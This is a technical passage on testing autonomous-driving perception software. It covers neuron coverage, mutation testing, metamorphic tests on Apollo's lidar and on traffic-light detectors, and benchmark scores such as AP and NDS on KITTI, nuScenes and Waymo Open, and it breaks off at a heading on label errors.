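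Parallel Domain, which sells simulation software, advertises that customers can test new sensor arrangements by changing a configuration instead of recording everything again. That would work only if the simulated data were close enough to what the real sensors would measure. Either way, a test set needs regular upkeep. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) treats maintenance as a stage in the life of a safety-related dataset, alongside collecting, labelling and selecting data.

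Labelling limits how quickly a team can add clips. A 20-second clip with 200 frames and eight objects per frame needs 1,600 boxes, which would take one person almost four and a half hours at ten seconds per box. In the survey by Lou and colleagues, 68 percent of respondents rated better labelling tools as important or very important, a larger share than for any of the other three needs listed. Several of the companies they interviewed outsourced or crowdsourced the work but still worried about mistakes in the labels.

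Automatic labelling has made this less of a bottleneck. Motional reports that its offline program approaches the accuracy of human labels and can process any amount of data from its fleet. The program has an advantage over the software in the car because it can use later frames. But if both learned from similar data, they may miss the same objects, and the test will then count those misses as correct because the labels are missing too. People still need to check at least the clips that a release decision depends on.

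A team can also overfit its test set, so that the software improves more on those clips than on the road. Training can cause this. In the loop that Karpathy described, each failure also produces similar training examples, so the clip is no longer an independent test.

It can also happen through selection alone. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a network on the same 100 clips, and each version has a 90 percent chance of passing any given clip. If their results vary independently, the best version will typically pass about 95 clips, although it is no better than the others. Real versions share many weaknesses, so the effect is usually smaller, but it grows as the team tries more versions. Motional promotes the best of its promising daily releases and then validates it in a separate campaign. Such a campaign corrects for lucky selection only if it includes scenes that were not used to choose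 the version.

The usual protection is to keep some labels secret from the developers. *WOD-E2E* (2025), a public Waymo dataset of rare driving situations, does this for a competition between end-to-end systems. Entrants get human ratings of possible trajectories for the validation recordings but not the test recordings. A company can do the same by having a separate team hold a set of clips and show developers only the final result. Each time developers change the network in response to a result, the hidden set loses some of its independence, so the team has to replace clips from time to time.

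## Experiments that apply software-testing ideas to neural networks

Engineers with a collection of recorded clips need to judge how thorough it is and to produce new test inputs without labelling each one by hand. Programmers have long had techniques for both tasks, and since 2017 researchers have tried to adapt them to neural networks.

### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage is meant to replace code coverage, which is of little use for networks. It is the share of a network's units, also called neurons, whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one input in the test set. If N is the set of neurons, T the set of test inputs and t the threshold, then

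neuron coverage = (number of neurons n in N with out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T) / (number of neurons in N)

The outputs are scaled for each input so that the lowest in a layer is 0 and the highest is 1. Here is a toy layer with four neurons and two test images:

| Neuron | Output for an image of a person | Output for an image of a car |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 |
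| D | 0.0 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the image of the person activates A and C, so coverage is 50 percent. The image of the car adds B, which raises coverage to 75 percent. Together, the two images give 50 percent coverage with a threshold of 0.5 and 100 percent with a threshold of 0.

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a test set activates, and a program that creates test images. The program takes several networks trained for the same task and alters an image until they disagree, while also trying to activate neurons that no earlier image has activated. If one network steers left and the others steer right, at least one of them is wrong, so nobody has to label the image. The program misses mistakes that all the networks share. The paper argued that neuron coverage distinguishes between test sets far better than code coverage does.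 Even a standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits activated only 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 percent of the neurons in three networks.

DeepTest, a tool published the following year, applied the idea to driving. It added effects such as rain, fog and lens distortion to road images, and kept the changes that increased neuron coverage. It then checked whether a network still produced roughly the same steering angle. DeepTest found many inconsistent angles in three networks that had done well in a public competition.

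*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cited experiments in which 25 random inputs reached almost 100 percent neuron coverage, and noted that further testing still found new failures. Engineers therefore can't rely on neuron coverage to decide when they have tested enough.

### The experiment with 2,095 test sets

The most thorough challenge to neuron coverage came from Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They used eight networks: four that read handwritten digits, two that classify small photographs and two that choose a steering angle. To make each test set, they ran an adversarial attack on 100 images, changing pixel values slightly to make the network fail. They also rewarded the attack for spreading activity more evenly across the neurons, which tended to raise coverage. By varying the weight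 of this reward, they produced 2,095 test sets with different levels of coverage.

They then measured how often the network failed on each set, how natural the images looked according to two standard formulas, and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the possible classes. If coverage is a good goal, all three should improve as it rises. They calculated 64 correlations for each property and called a correlation strong if it was at least 0.7:

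| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlations with coverage | Negative correlations with coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Failures found | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Natural appearance | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Evenly spread answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

One of their examples shows how a program can raise coverage without testing a network more thoroughly. They took 300 images of digits, 30 of each digit, that a network had classified correctly. Images of an 8 happened to activate more of this network's neurons than images of other digits did. When the program altered the images to increase coverage by about 40 percent, it pushed many of them towards an 8, and the network then classified 45 percent of the images as an 8.

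Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold, so a coverage figure cannot be interpreted without it. Averaged over the eight networks, the unaltered images covered 85.6 percent of the neurons at a threshold of 0 and 1.2 percent at a threshold of 0.75.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also examined images made by DeepXplore and DeepTest. Many were completely white but still had the steering angle of the original road scene as their label, so a network's failure to predict that angle is not a real error.

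One weakness of the experiment is that it counts only successful attacks as failures. As the weight of the coverage goal rose from zero to its maximum, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 65 to 35 percent, but almost any second goal would have lowered it somewhat. The results are therefore strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a target when creating test images, but weaker evidence about whether it is useful for rating a set of real photographs.

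*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the failures credited to high coverage probably came from the adversarial search that produced the images. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same study found no significant correlation between coverage and errors on natural images. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared a coverage-guided generator with an ordinary adversarial attack, and *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with more datasets and networks. The ordinary attack found more errors, and retraining on the images from one method did not correct the errors found by the other.

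### The successors of neuron coverage

Guo and colleagues reviewed 89 papers on coverage-guided testing and concluded, much like the critics, that the original idea of activating more of a network does not reliably reveal more errors. They also found that coverage correlates only weakly with robustness and fairness. Researchers are still pursuing coverage and have proposed many other ways to measure it.

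Surprise coverage, one of the better-supported measures, calculates how far the neurons' outputs for each test image are from their outputs for the training images, and checks whether the test set includes images at many different distances. Several studies in the review found that it tracks errors better than neuron coverage. One of them also found that the number of object classes in a test set hardly affects surprise coverage but does affect neuron coverage, at least when there are few classes. An engineer who wants a test set that is both difficult and varied therefore can't rely on either measure alone.

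A newer measure, Neural Coverage (NLC), needs no threshold because it uses the variance of the neurons' outputs and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, showed that adding test inputs can lower the variance. For example, a neuron that outputs 10 and −10 for two images has a variance of 100. Adding two images with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so the larger test set has lower coverage. NLC avoids such drops by ignoring any input that would lower the figure, but this makes the result depend on the order of the images. If the images with 5 and −5 come first, the final figure is 62.5, and if they come last, it is 100. When Kim, Humbatova and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times, the lowest result was up to 10.42 percent below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so a team can't use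 it to decide when to stop testing.

Most of this research uses networks very different from the detectors in cars. LeNet, a small network for reading digits, appears in 50 of the studies that Guo and colleagues reviewed. An exception is *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), which used neuron coverage to choose simulated scenes for Apollo. In 300 rounds with each sensor arrangement, Apollo detected obstacles best with camera and lidar together and worst with the camera alone. Random changes to a scene can also reveal weaknesses, so these results don't prove that using neuron coverage helped.

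### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well a test set catches faults. A programmer makes copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault. The test set "kills" a mutant if at least one test that passes on the original program fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed. For example, the wrong braking formula `speed * 10 / deceleration` gives the correct distance at 20 metres per second, so it survives a test set that uses only that speed, and the programmer learns that the test set needs a second one.

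*DeepMutation* (2018) proposed two ways to make mutants of a network. Engineers can damage the training data or the training program and then train a new network, or they can damage a finished network directly, such as by changing its weights. The second way is much faster, but few real faults arise like that. Developers are more likely to train with wrong labels or too little data than to accidentally alter the weights of a finished network.

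DeepCrime, a later tool, therefore imitates mistakes that developers have made. According to *DeepMetis* (2021), it can introduce 24 kinds of fault. One deletes a chosen share of the training data, from 0 to 99 percent, and another changes how many times the training program goes through the data.

A perception team could use this to find gaps in its test clips. If the team trains a detector without any night-time images of cyclists, and it passes the same clips as the normal detector, the clips evidently don't test for cyclists at night. The team learns this without waiting for a real network to fail.

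### Random variation between trained networks

A mutant of an ordinary program gives the same result every time, so one failed test is enough to detect the deliberate fault. But training a network involves chance, because the weights usually start at random values and the program shuffles the training examples. Two networks trained in the same way will therefore give different results on some images. If a mutant fails on an image that the original gets right, the cause may be the deliberate fault or chance variation in training. *MuFF* (2025) identifies another source of chance, which is that mutation tools often pick at random which layers or training examples to damage.

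DeepCrime accounts for random variation between training runs by training the original network 20 times and each mutant 20 times. It counts a mutant as killed only if the two groups' results differ by more than chance would explain. Suppose the original networks average 95.0 percent accuracy, the mutants average 94.6 percent, and networks in each group typically deviate from their average by 0.3 points. Comparing one original with one mutant then has a typical error of 0.3 × √2 = 0.42 points, which is larger than the 0.4-point difference between the averages. With 20 of each, the error falls to 0.42/√20 = 0.09 points, so a 0.4-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

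This certainty requires a lot of computation. Training 25 networks 20 times each, the original plus one mutant for each of the 24 kinds of fault, takes 500 runs. At 14 hours per run, a realistic figure for a traffic-light detector, that would take one machine almost ten months. The tool MuFF instead introduces faults into networks that are already trained, and is designed to give more stable verdicts without retraining.

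Using averages to decide whether tests expose a mutant also works better for large test sets than for single clips. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) instead trains each mutant several times and calculates the probability that each test input exposes it. It calculates the same probabilities for networks with real faults from public collections, then checks how closely the two patterns match. If they don't match, a high mutation score is weak evidence that a test set can catch real faults.

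There is some evidence that mutation testing works better than the older coverage measures. Guo and colleagues describe a 2020 comparison in which mutation scores responded more clearly than neuron coverage to the number of errors a test set revealed. But a good score is hard to define. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues used DeepCrime to make 101 mutants of a network that classifies small photographs, and the usual test set killed only 44 of them. The other 57 aren't necessarily serious faults that the test set missed, because a network trained on slightly less data may be just as good as the original. No test should kill such a mutant, and nobody knows exactly how many of the 57 are like this.

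They also tested the mutants with slightly altered images that had not changed any of the original network's answers. These images killed 46 mutants, two more than the usual test set. Images that don't change a network's answers can therefore still help catch regressions in a later version.

### Metamorphic relations

Coverage and mutation scores rate a test set, but somebody still has to supply the correct answers. Metamorphic tests, such as the label-free requirement of Hu and colleagues, avoid most of this work. Let f be the perception software, x an input and τ a change to the input. The test then checks whether a relation R holds between the two outputs:

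R( f(x), f(τ(x)) )

For instance, if the transformation τ mirrors an image from left to right, the bounding boxes should move to the mirrored positions. This relation is reasonable for pedestrians but wrong for a sign with an arrow, because the mirrored sign has a different meaning. Choosing a relation that holds is the hardest part of the method.

In 2018, two researchers used metamorphic testing on Apollo's lidar perception, and they published the study in 2019. Apollo uses a map to define a region of interest, the roads and junctions where the car could drive. It is supposed to ignore lidar points outside this region, such as those from trees and buildings. A neural network then looks for obstacles among the remaining points, and further code draws a box around each one.

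The researchers reasoned that a few extra points outside the region should never make an obstacle inside it disappear. Let A be a lidar frame, A′ the same frame with extra points outside the region, and O and O′ the sets of obstacles that Apollo reports for them. The relation is

O ⊆ O′

In other words, every obstacle reported for the original frame should also be in the second list. They took real lidar frames published by Baidu, scattered 10, 100 or 1,000 points at random outside the region, and compared 1,000 pairs of results for each number. For simplicity, they checked only whether the number of obstacles had fallen:

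| Points added | Pairs in which Apollo reported fewer obstacles |
|---|---|
| 10 | 27 of 1,000 (2.7%) |
| 100 | 121 of 1,000 (12.1%) |
| 1,000 | 335 of 1,000 (33.5%) |

A frame normally had more than 100,000 points, so even 1,000 extra points added less than 1 percent. In one case, the system stopped detecting a pedestrian on the road after the researchers added only ten points. They reported the problem to Baidu, and the Apollo team confirmed that it could happen and suggested training the network on more varied data.

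This is a good example of what metamorphic testing can do, since nobody had to label any of the 3,000 frames. But the rates need careful reading, because counting obstacles is an imperfect check. If one obstacle disappears and a false one appears elsewhere, the count stays the same and the test misses the error. If Apollo first reports two boxes for one lorry and then correctly reports one, the count falls although the result has improved. The relation itself would also count this as an error, because it treats every obstacle in the first list as real.

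The extra points were not very realistic either. Raindrops and insects do cause stray points, but a drop that reflects a laser pulse can also weaken or block the return from whatever is behind it, and drops are not spread evenly through the space around a car. The experiment also left out Apollo's tracker, which may keep following an obstacle that detection misses for a single frame. The 2.7 percent figure is therefore not the probability that a car on the road fails to detect an obstacle.

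The test did not locate the fault. According to Apollo's documentation, hand-written code should have deleted the extra points before the network received the frame. If that code let some through, an ordinary unit test could have found the bug by putting in ten points outside the region and checking that none came out. If the code worked, the developers would have to look for the cause in the later steps.

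### Cars inserted into recordings

Adding stray points is easy, whereas adding a whole car is not, especially if the software combines several sensors. The car must appear at the same place and angle in the camera image and the lidar cloud. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MultiTest*, built a tool that does this in several steps:

1. It picks one of 1,674 three-dimensional car models and finds a free place on the road in a real recording.
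2. It calculates where the laser beams would hit the car, and draws the car as the camera would see it.
3. It removes the lidar points and pixels that the new car would hide.
4. It runs the detector and keeps the new scene only if the errors have become worse, with more weight on missed and false detections close to the sensor.

The relation is that the detector should report everything it reported before, plus the new car. If m is the original scene, o the inserted car, m + o the combined scene and box(o) the car's known position, then

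f(m + o) ≈ f(m) ∪ {box(o)}

The ≈ sign allows small shifts, because a detector's boxes nearly always move slightly when the scene changes. The relation would also be wrong if the new car hid an old one, so the tool ignores any object that is more than 90 percent hidden. An object that is 85 percent hidden still counts, so a person might also struggle to see some of the "missed" cars.

Gao and colleagues started with 200 scenes from KITTI and tested four detectors that output three-dimensional boxes. They compared the guided search, which keeps only the scenes that make the errors worse, with random insertion. These are the average numbers of failures per detector:

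| Failure | Random insertion | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Missed car | 72 | 108 |
| False detection | 45 | 50 |
| Badly placed box | 35 | 36 |

The guided search found about 50% more missed cars than random insertion did, but hardly more failures of other kinds. The detector's average precision fell by 22.8 points with the guided search and by 9.0 points with random insertion. Because the search looks for scenes that make the detector fail, these figures measure how many failures a tester can find, not how often the detector would fail in traffic.

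The inserted cars were much more consistent between the camera and lidar than those from earlier methods. When Gao and colleagues projected each car's lidar box onto the image, it overlapped the car's image box with an average IoU of 0.82. Copying cars from other recordings gave 0.31, and combining two older single-sensor tools gave 0.01. When the camera and lidar show a car in different places, a detection failure is weak evidence of a fault in the detector.

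Retraining the detectors with some of the new scenes improved their average precision by 24 percent on average. The test scenes came from the same tool as the added training scenes, so the detectors may have improved partly by adapting to the tool's artificial cars.

### Altered traffic lights

A study of traffic lights measured the effect of retraining on real images as well. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TigAug*, altered photographs in twelve ways. Seven of these imitate weather or camera problems, such as fog or motion blur, and should leave the detector's answer unchanged:

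f(τ(x)) ≈ f(x)

The other five change the lights themselves, for example by turning red lights green or rotating a horizontal light to a vertical position. The detector's answer should then change in the same way:

f(τ(x)) ≈ τ(f(x))

Lu and colleagues used two public collections with about 46,600 labeled images in total. The tool calculated labels for the altered images from the existing ones. They report the results as mean average precision, which averages precision over the classes of light and several IoU thresholds, rather than as a number of failures. Across four types of detector, mean average precision fell by an average of 39.8 percent on the altered images. The average drop ranged from 17.1 percent for lights made smaller to 63.9 percent for rotated lights.

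Retraining on some of the altered images raised the score on other altered images by 67.5 percent on average, but made almost no difference on the original photographs. For example, the detector YOLOv5 scored 0.615 on the original photographs from one collection before retraining, and its retrained versions averaged the same.

This result may mean that the retrained detectors became better at handling fog and blur, which the original photographs contain too rarely to show the improvement. The detectors may instead have learned to cope with the marks left by image editing. Testing them on real photographs taken in fog would help to decide between the two explanations.

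People who inspected the altered images judged 27.9 percent of them unnatural. The share was below 10 percent for rain, blur, poor exposure and smaller lights, but between 32 and 56 percent for each of the other seven changes. When Lu and colleagues removed the unnatural images, the original detectors' scores fell less, so those images caused part of the reported drop.

The relations also do not always hold. If the added snow completely covers a distant traffic light, the correct answer changes, and a detector that reports nothing there is right. To count such cases as errors, a tester would need to argue that the car should keep track of the light from earlier frames, which is a requirement for the tracker rather than for a detector that processes single images.

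### From generated failures to failures on the road

Mismatched labels are a general problem with generated tests. Guo and colleagues describe a study in which people and programs checked images from several generators. The images were often valid pictures of something, but many no longer matched their labels. In another study they cite, generators produced many nearly identical failures, and retraining on them sometimes made a network more fragile.

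None of the experiments above measured how the tested networks later performed on the road. To find out whether failures in generated tests predict failures on the road, researchers could test ten versions of a detector with a tool such as MultiTest, rank them by the number of cars they miss, and compare this ranking with one from later road recordings. If the rankings agree, developers could use the generated tests to choose between versions before driving with them.

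Until then, a generated failure is best treated as a lead to check against real recordings. Suppose the detector misses an inserted car when it is half hidden behind a van. Engineers can search their fleet's recordings for real cars in that position and label those few scenes. If the detector misses some of these cars too, the weakness is real, and the recordings can become new test clips. If it detects every such car in 50 independent recordings, the artificial car may have been the problem, although by the 3/n rule the detector could still miss up to 6 percent of real cars in that position.

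## Benchmarks on labelled driving datasets

Most outsiders cannot check a company's test results because they cannot search its fleet recordings. A public benchmark gives every team the same recordings, labels and scoring rule. Research on three-dimensional detection relies mainly on the KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo Open Dataset benchmarks.

### From a drive to a test set

Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) built the *nuScenes* dataset by driving two small electric cars around Boston and Singapore and keeping 15 hours of recordings, covering 242 kilometres. From these they picked 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds by hand, favouring busy junctions, roadworks, jaywalkers and rare objects such as ambulances. Labellers then went through two frames per second and drew a box around each object from 23 classes that at least one lidar or radar point had hit.

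The labelling produced 1.4 million boxes. According to *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024), it took about 7,937 hours and cost $100,000, or about 20 seconds and 7 cents per box.

The organisers then split the scenes by purpose. Waymo Open has 798 scenes for training, 202 for comparing versions during development and 150 for the final test. The organisers keep the test labels secret, so entrants submit their detector's boxes and receive a score. The test scenes also come from a separate geographical area, so a detector can't benefit from having the same streets in its training data.

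The test set's 150 scenes add up to 50 minutes of driving, which by the 3/n rule is far too little to demonstrate a low failure rate. Because people choose scenes that are interesting, as in nuScenes, the error rate on them is not the error rate in ordinary driving.

### Average precision

Average precision (AP) combines a detector's precision and recall at every score cut-off. If p(r) is the precision at recall r, then

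AP = ∫₀¹ max{ p(r′) : r′ ≥ r } dr

The maximum means that each level of recall gets the best precision the detector reaches at that recall or a higher one. Suppose a test set contains four pedestrians and a detector reports five boxes. Lowering the cut-off adds the boxes one at a time:

| Score of the added box | Matches a label? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
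| 0.8 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | No | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | No | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75. The detector never finds the fourth pedestrian, so precision counts as zero over the last quarter of the recall range. AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69. If the first false box had a score of 0.95 instead of 0.7, the detector would find the same three people, but AP would fall to 0.56. AP is therefore higher when a detector gives its correct boxes higher scores than its false ones. But a car runs its detector with one fixed score cut-off, and AP does not measure how many people the detector misses at that cut-off.

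Waymo Open ranks detectors by APH, a variant of average precision that also accounts for heading. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) introduced it because planning depends on which way a vehicle is facing. A correct box counts fully if its heading is right, half if it is 90 degrees off and not at all if it points backwards.

### The nuScenes detection score

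Caesar and colleagues also changed the matching rule. If a pedestrian's box is half a metre wide and the detector places it half a metre to the side, the IoU is zero, although the detector has clearly detected the pedestrian. nuScenes therefore matches boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground. It calculates AP with distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, leaving out the parts of the precision-recall curve where either value is below 10 percent. The mean average precision (mAP) is the average of these results over the four limits and ten object classes.

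The 4-metre limit is loose. If a person is standing on the pavement and the detector places them in the car's lane, 3 metres from their true position, the detection counts as correct under that limit but not under the other three.

The nuScenes detection score (NDS) adds five average errors, which the benchmark measures on matched boxes only:

NDS = 1/10 × [ 5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error)) ]

The sum covers errors in position, size, heading, speed and attributes, such as whether a person is sitting or standing. Here are two detectors from the 2019 paper:

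| | PointPillars (lidar) | MonoDIS (camera) |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | 30.5% | 30.4% |
| Position error | 0.52 m | 0.74 m |
| Size error (1 − IoU after alignment) | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Heading error | 0.50 radians | 0.55 radians |
| Speed error | 0.32 m/s | 1.55 m/s |
| Attribute error | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| NDS | 45.3% | 38.4% |
| AP for pedestrians | 59.7% | 37.0% |
| AP for bicycles | 1.1% | 24.5% |

For PointPillars, the calculation is (5 × 0.305 + 0.48 + 0.71 + 0.50 + 0.68 + 0.63) / 10 = 0.45. MonoDIS scores zero for speed estimation because its error is above 1 m/s, and an error of 10 m/s would also score zero. The formula also penalises a position error of one metre as much as an orientation error of 57 degrees (one radian), which has no basis in accident risk.

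The last row matters more for safety than the overall score, NDS. PointPillars has the higher NDS but hardly detects bicycles, whose thin frames reflect few laser pulses. A developer who chose a detector by NDS alone would miss this weakness.

### How the three datasets differ

| | KITTI | nuScenes | Waymo Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2012 | 2019 | 2019 |
| Places | Karlsruhe | Boston, Singapore | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View |
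| Hours | 1.5 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| Labelled lidar frames | 15,000 | 40,000 | 230,000 |
| 3D boxes | 80,000 | 1.4 million | 12 million |
| Sensors | 4 cameras, 1 lidar | 6 cameras, 1 lidar, 5 radars | 5 cameras, 5 lidars |
| Night and rain | No | Yes | Yes |
| Matching | IoU | Centre distance | IoU |
| Main score | AP | NDS | APH |

KITTI has labels only for objects in front of the car. Its official cvlibs page, *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, lists 7,481 training and 7,518 test images. That is too few to compare some designs. When Caesar and colleagues trained PointPillars and a simple camera detector on as much data as KITTI contains, the two performed about equally, but with more data PointPillars outperformed the camera detector.

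Scores have risen a great deal. The best entry in the first nuScenes challenge, in 2019, had an NDS of 63.3 percent. On Waymo Open, *STELLAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reported a leading test score of 81.8 APH in May 2026, compared with 80.2 for the best earlier method. The comparison excludes entries that combine several networks, use future frames or average over altered copies of the input, and it uses the harder of Waymo's two difficulty levels, which includes objects hit by five or fewer lidar points. On the validation scenes, STELLAR scored 80.2 and PointPillars 57.8.

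STELLAR's lead comes partly from its training data. Li and colleagues, who work at Waymo, trained it on 50 million examples from the company's own vehicles before adapting it to the public dataset. A smaller version scored 66.8 on validation scenes when trained only on the public data, 71.5 after training on the large collection, and 75.7 after a further round with human labels. Other teams can use the ranking to see which combination of network design, data and training works best on these scenes, but not which design is best on its own.

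A high score in one place may also not carry over to another. Sun and colleagues trained the same type of detector on different parts of Waymo Open. In the suburbs, a vehicle detector scored 44.0 APH after training on suburban scenes and 36.7 after training on San Francisco scenes. For pedestrians in San Francisco, the score was 47.6 with local training data and 29.7 with suburban data. The suburban scenes contained a tenth as many pedestrian boxes as the San Francisco scenes, so a shortage of examples probably explains part of that gap.

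A detector's performance can also depend on the sensors used to record the data. Turnbull (2024), in *Evaluation of 3D Object Detection Models in Autonomous Driving Software*, tested Autoware's CenterPoint on Waymo Open and on recordings from an Edinburgh car park, where people crossed 5 to 40 metres in front of a stationary car. The detector did reasonably well in the car park but poorly on Waymo Open. Turnbull attributes the poor result to differences between Waymo Open and the detector's training data. Autoware's developers trained an earlier release mostly on nuScenes, which has about 34,000 lidar points per frame, whereas Waymo Open has 177,000.

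### Two detectors that each find 90 of 100 pedestrians

Suppose two detectors each find 90 of the 100 pedestrians in a test set. Detector A misses ten who are more than 60 metres away, and detector B misses ten who are within 15 metres. Both have a recall of 90 percent, and if their confidence scores and false detections are also alike, they have the same average precision (AP).

At 50 km/h, the car covers 60 metres in 4.3 seconds and 15 metres in 1.1 seconds. Its braking distance is 19 metres, so if detector A finds a person at 55 metres, the car can stop with 36 metres to spare. If a person steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead, the car hits them at about 24 km/h even if it brakes at once, and it doesn't brake if detector B misses them.

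Results by distance help to distinguish such detectors. For the PointPillars baseline on Waymo Open, Sun and colleagues reported an overall AP of 62.1 for pedestrians at the easier level, with 71.3 within 30 metres, 60.1 from 30 to 50 metres and 47.0 beyond 50 metres. But even the nearest band combines people 5 metres away with people 29 metres away, and it includes people behind the car.

Frame counts also include the same person many times. Waymo Open contains 2.8 million pedestrian boxes but only about 23,000 pedestrian tracks, an average of about 120 boxes per track. Missing one person for a whole track of that length therefore lowers a detector's score no more than missing 120 people for a tenth of a second each. The dataset has only 620 cyclist tracks, so even if a detector missed none of them, its true miss rate could still be as high as about one cyclist in 200 by the 3/n rule.

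Waymo's scoring ignores any labelled object without lidar points. If a lidar fails to register a person in dark clothing, the benchmark does not count the miss, although a car would still have to avoid that person.

### Weighting errors by their effect on driving

The simplest correction is to weight each object by the inverse of its distance. Suppose ten of the 100 pedestrians are 10 metres away, 80 are 40 metres away and ten are 70 metres away. Their weights add to 10/10 + 80/40 + 10/70 = 3.14. Detector A, which misses the farthest ten, has a weighted recall of 95 percent, and detector B, which misses the nearest ten, has 68 percent.

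Distance is only a rough guide to danger, since a person 10 metres behind the car usually matters less than one stepping into its lane 30 metres ahead. Philion and colleagues therefore proposed a measure that uses a planner. They give the planner the labelled objects, then the detector's output, and compare the two predictions of where the car will go. If P(x) is the probability of position x with the labels and Q(x) the probability with the detector's output, the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

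D = Σ P(x) × ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

For example, suppose the planner gives a 90 percent probability to stopping and 10 percent to driving on when its input includes a pedestrian, and the reverse when the detector misses the pedestrian. Then D = 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9) = 1.76. If the detector misses a parked car behind the vehicle and the probabilities stay the same, D is 0.

The measure depends on the planner being right. If a planner wrongly ignores pedestrians at the kerb, D is 0 even when the detector misses one. A team that changes its planner would also have to rescore all its detectors.

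Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested how well such scores predict driving. They trained eight types of lidar detector and saved each one after 36 and 72 hours of training, which gave them 16 detectors. Each detector then drove 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in the simulator CARLA, with the same tracker, planner and controller. They compared its detection scores with its number of collisions and with CARLA's driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures rise and fall exactly together, and 0 that they are unrelated. The table gives sizes only, without plus or minus signs:

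| Detection measure | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| AP weighted by heading | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Change in the end point of the planned path | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Ordinary detection scores predicted driving performance well, and better than the two planner-based measures did. Weighting average precision by inverse distance raised its correlation with collisions to 0.96 but lowered its correlation with the driving score. Schreier and colleagues explain that this weighting favours cautious cars, which complete less of their route.

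This is useful evidence for developers, because calculating the detection scores took four minutes per detector, while the simulated drives took three days. It is weaker evidence for ranking the measures. With 16 detectors, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.62 to 0.95, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. Including half-trained detectors widened the range of quality, which tends to raise correlations. The two planner-based measures were simpler than Philion and colleagues' divergence, which the experiment did not test.

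The detection scores also came from the same simulated drives as the collisions. In practice, a team calculates these scores on recordings made on other roads with other sensors, so the scores will probably be worse at predicting how the team's own car drives.

More recent work concerns end-to-end systems, which are scored on a planned path instead of a list of objects. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found no significant relation between the planned path's distance from a recorded human path and closed-loop driving scores (rank correlation −0.36). The combined score of NAVSIM, a newer benchmark on recorded data, predicted closed-loop scores much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems, though the system ranked third on NAVSIM came fifth in closed-loop driving.

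### Fog, snow and failed sensors

Most labelled frames show good conditions. In Waymo Open, 806 of the 1,000 training and validation scenes were recorded in daytime. In nuScenes, 19.4 percent of frames were recorded in rain and 11.6 percent at night. To cover poor conditions, robustness benchmarks such as nuScenes-C and Robo3D add artificial fog, snow, motion blur or sensor failures to existing recordings. The objects stay where they were, so the organisers can reuse the labels and measure how far each detector's score falls.

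Sensor failures are the easiest to imitate faithfully, since deleting a camera's images affects the software just as a camera that delivers none would. Artificial fog depends on a model of how droplets scatter light, and it also creates a problem with the labels. If the fog removes every lidar point from a distant car, a lidar detector can't find the car, and unless the organisers remove its label, the drop in the score reflects both the network's weakness and the lost information.

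Researchers could check whether artificial rain resembles real rain by adding it to dry nuScenes scenes and comparing the drop in a model's accuracy with the drop on real rainy scenes. But people walk less in the rain and may carry umbrellas, so the two sets of scenes would differ in more than the weather. A fairer comparison would need recordings of the same streets in both conditions.

Clean benchmarks also give developers little reason to prepare for a failed sensor. When Li and colleagues added camera images to a lidar-only version of STELLAR, its score rose only from 74.9 to 75.7. The camera could help far more when slush covers the lidar, but the ordinary test set doesn't measure that.

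An experiment by Caesar and colleagues gives some idea of how much missing data worsens detection. PointPillars normally combined ten lidar sweeps from the last half second. With a single sweep, its mAP fell from 28.8 to 21.9 percent and its average speed error rose from 0.30 to 1.21 m/s. They trained a separate network for each case, but a car whose sensor fails has to keep using a network trained on complete data, so its results could be worse.

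### Errors in the labels

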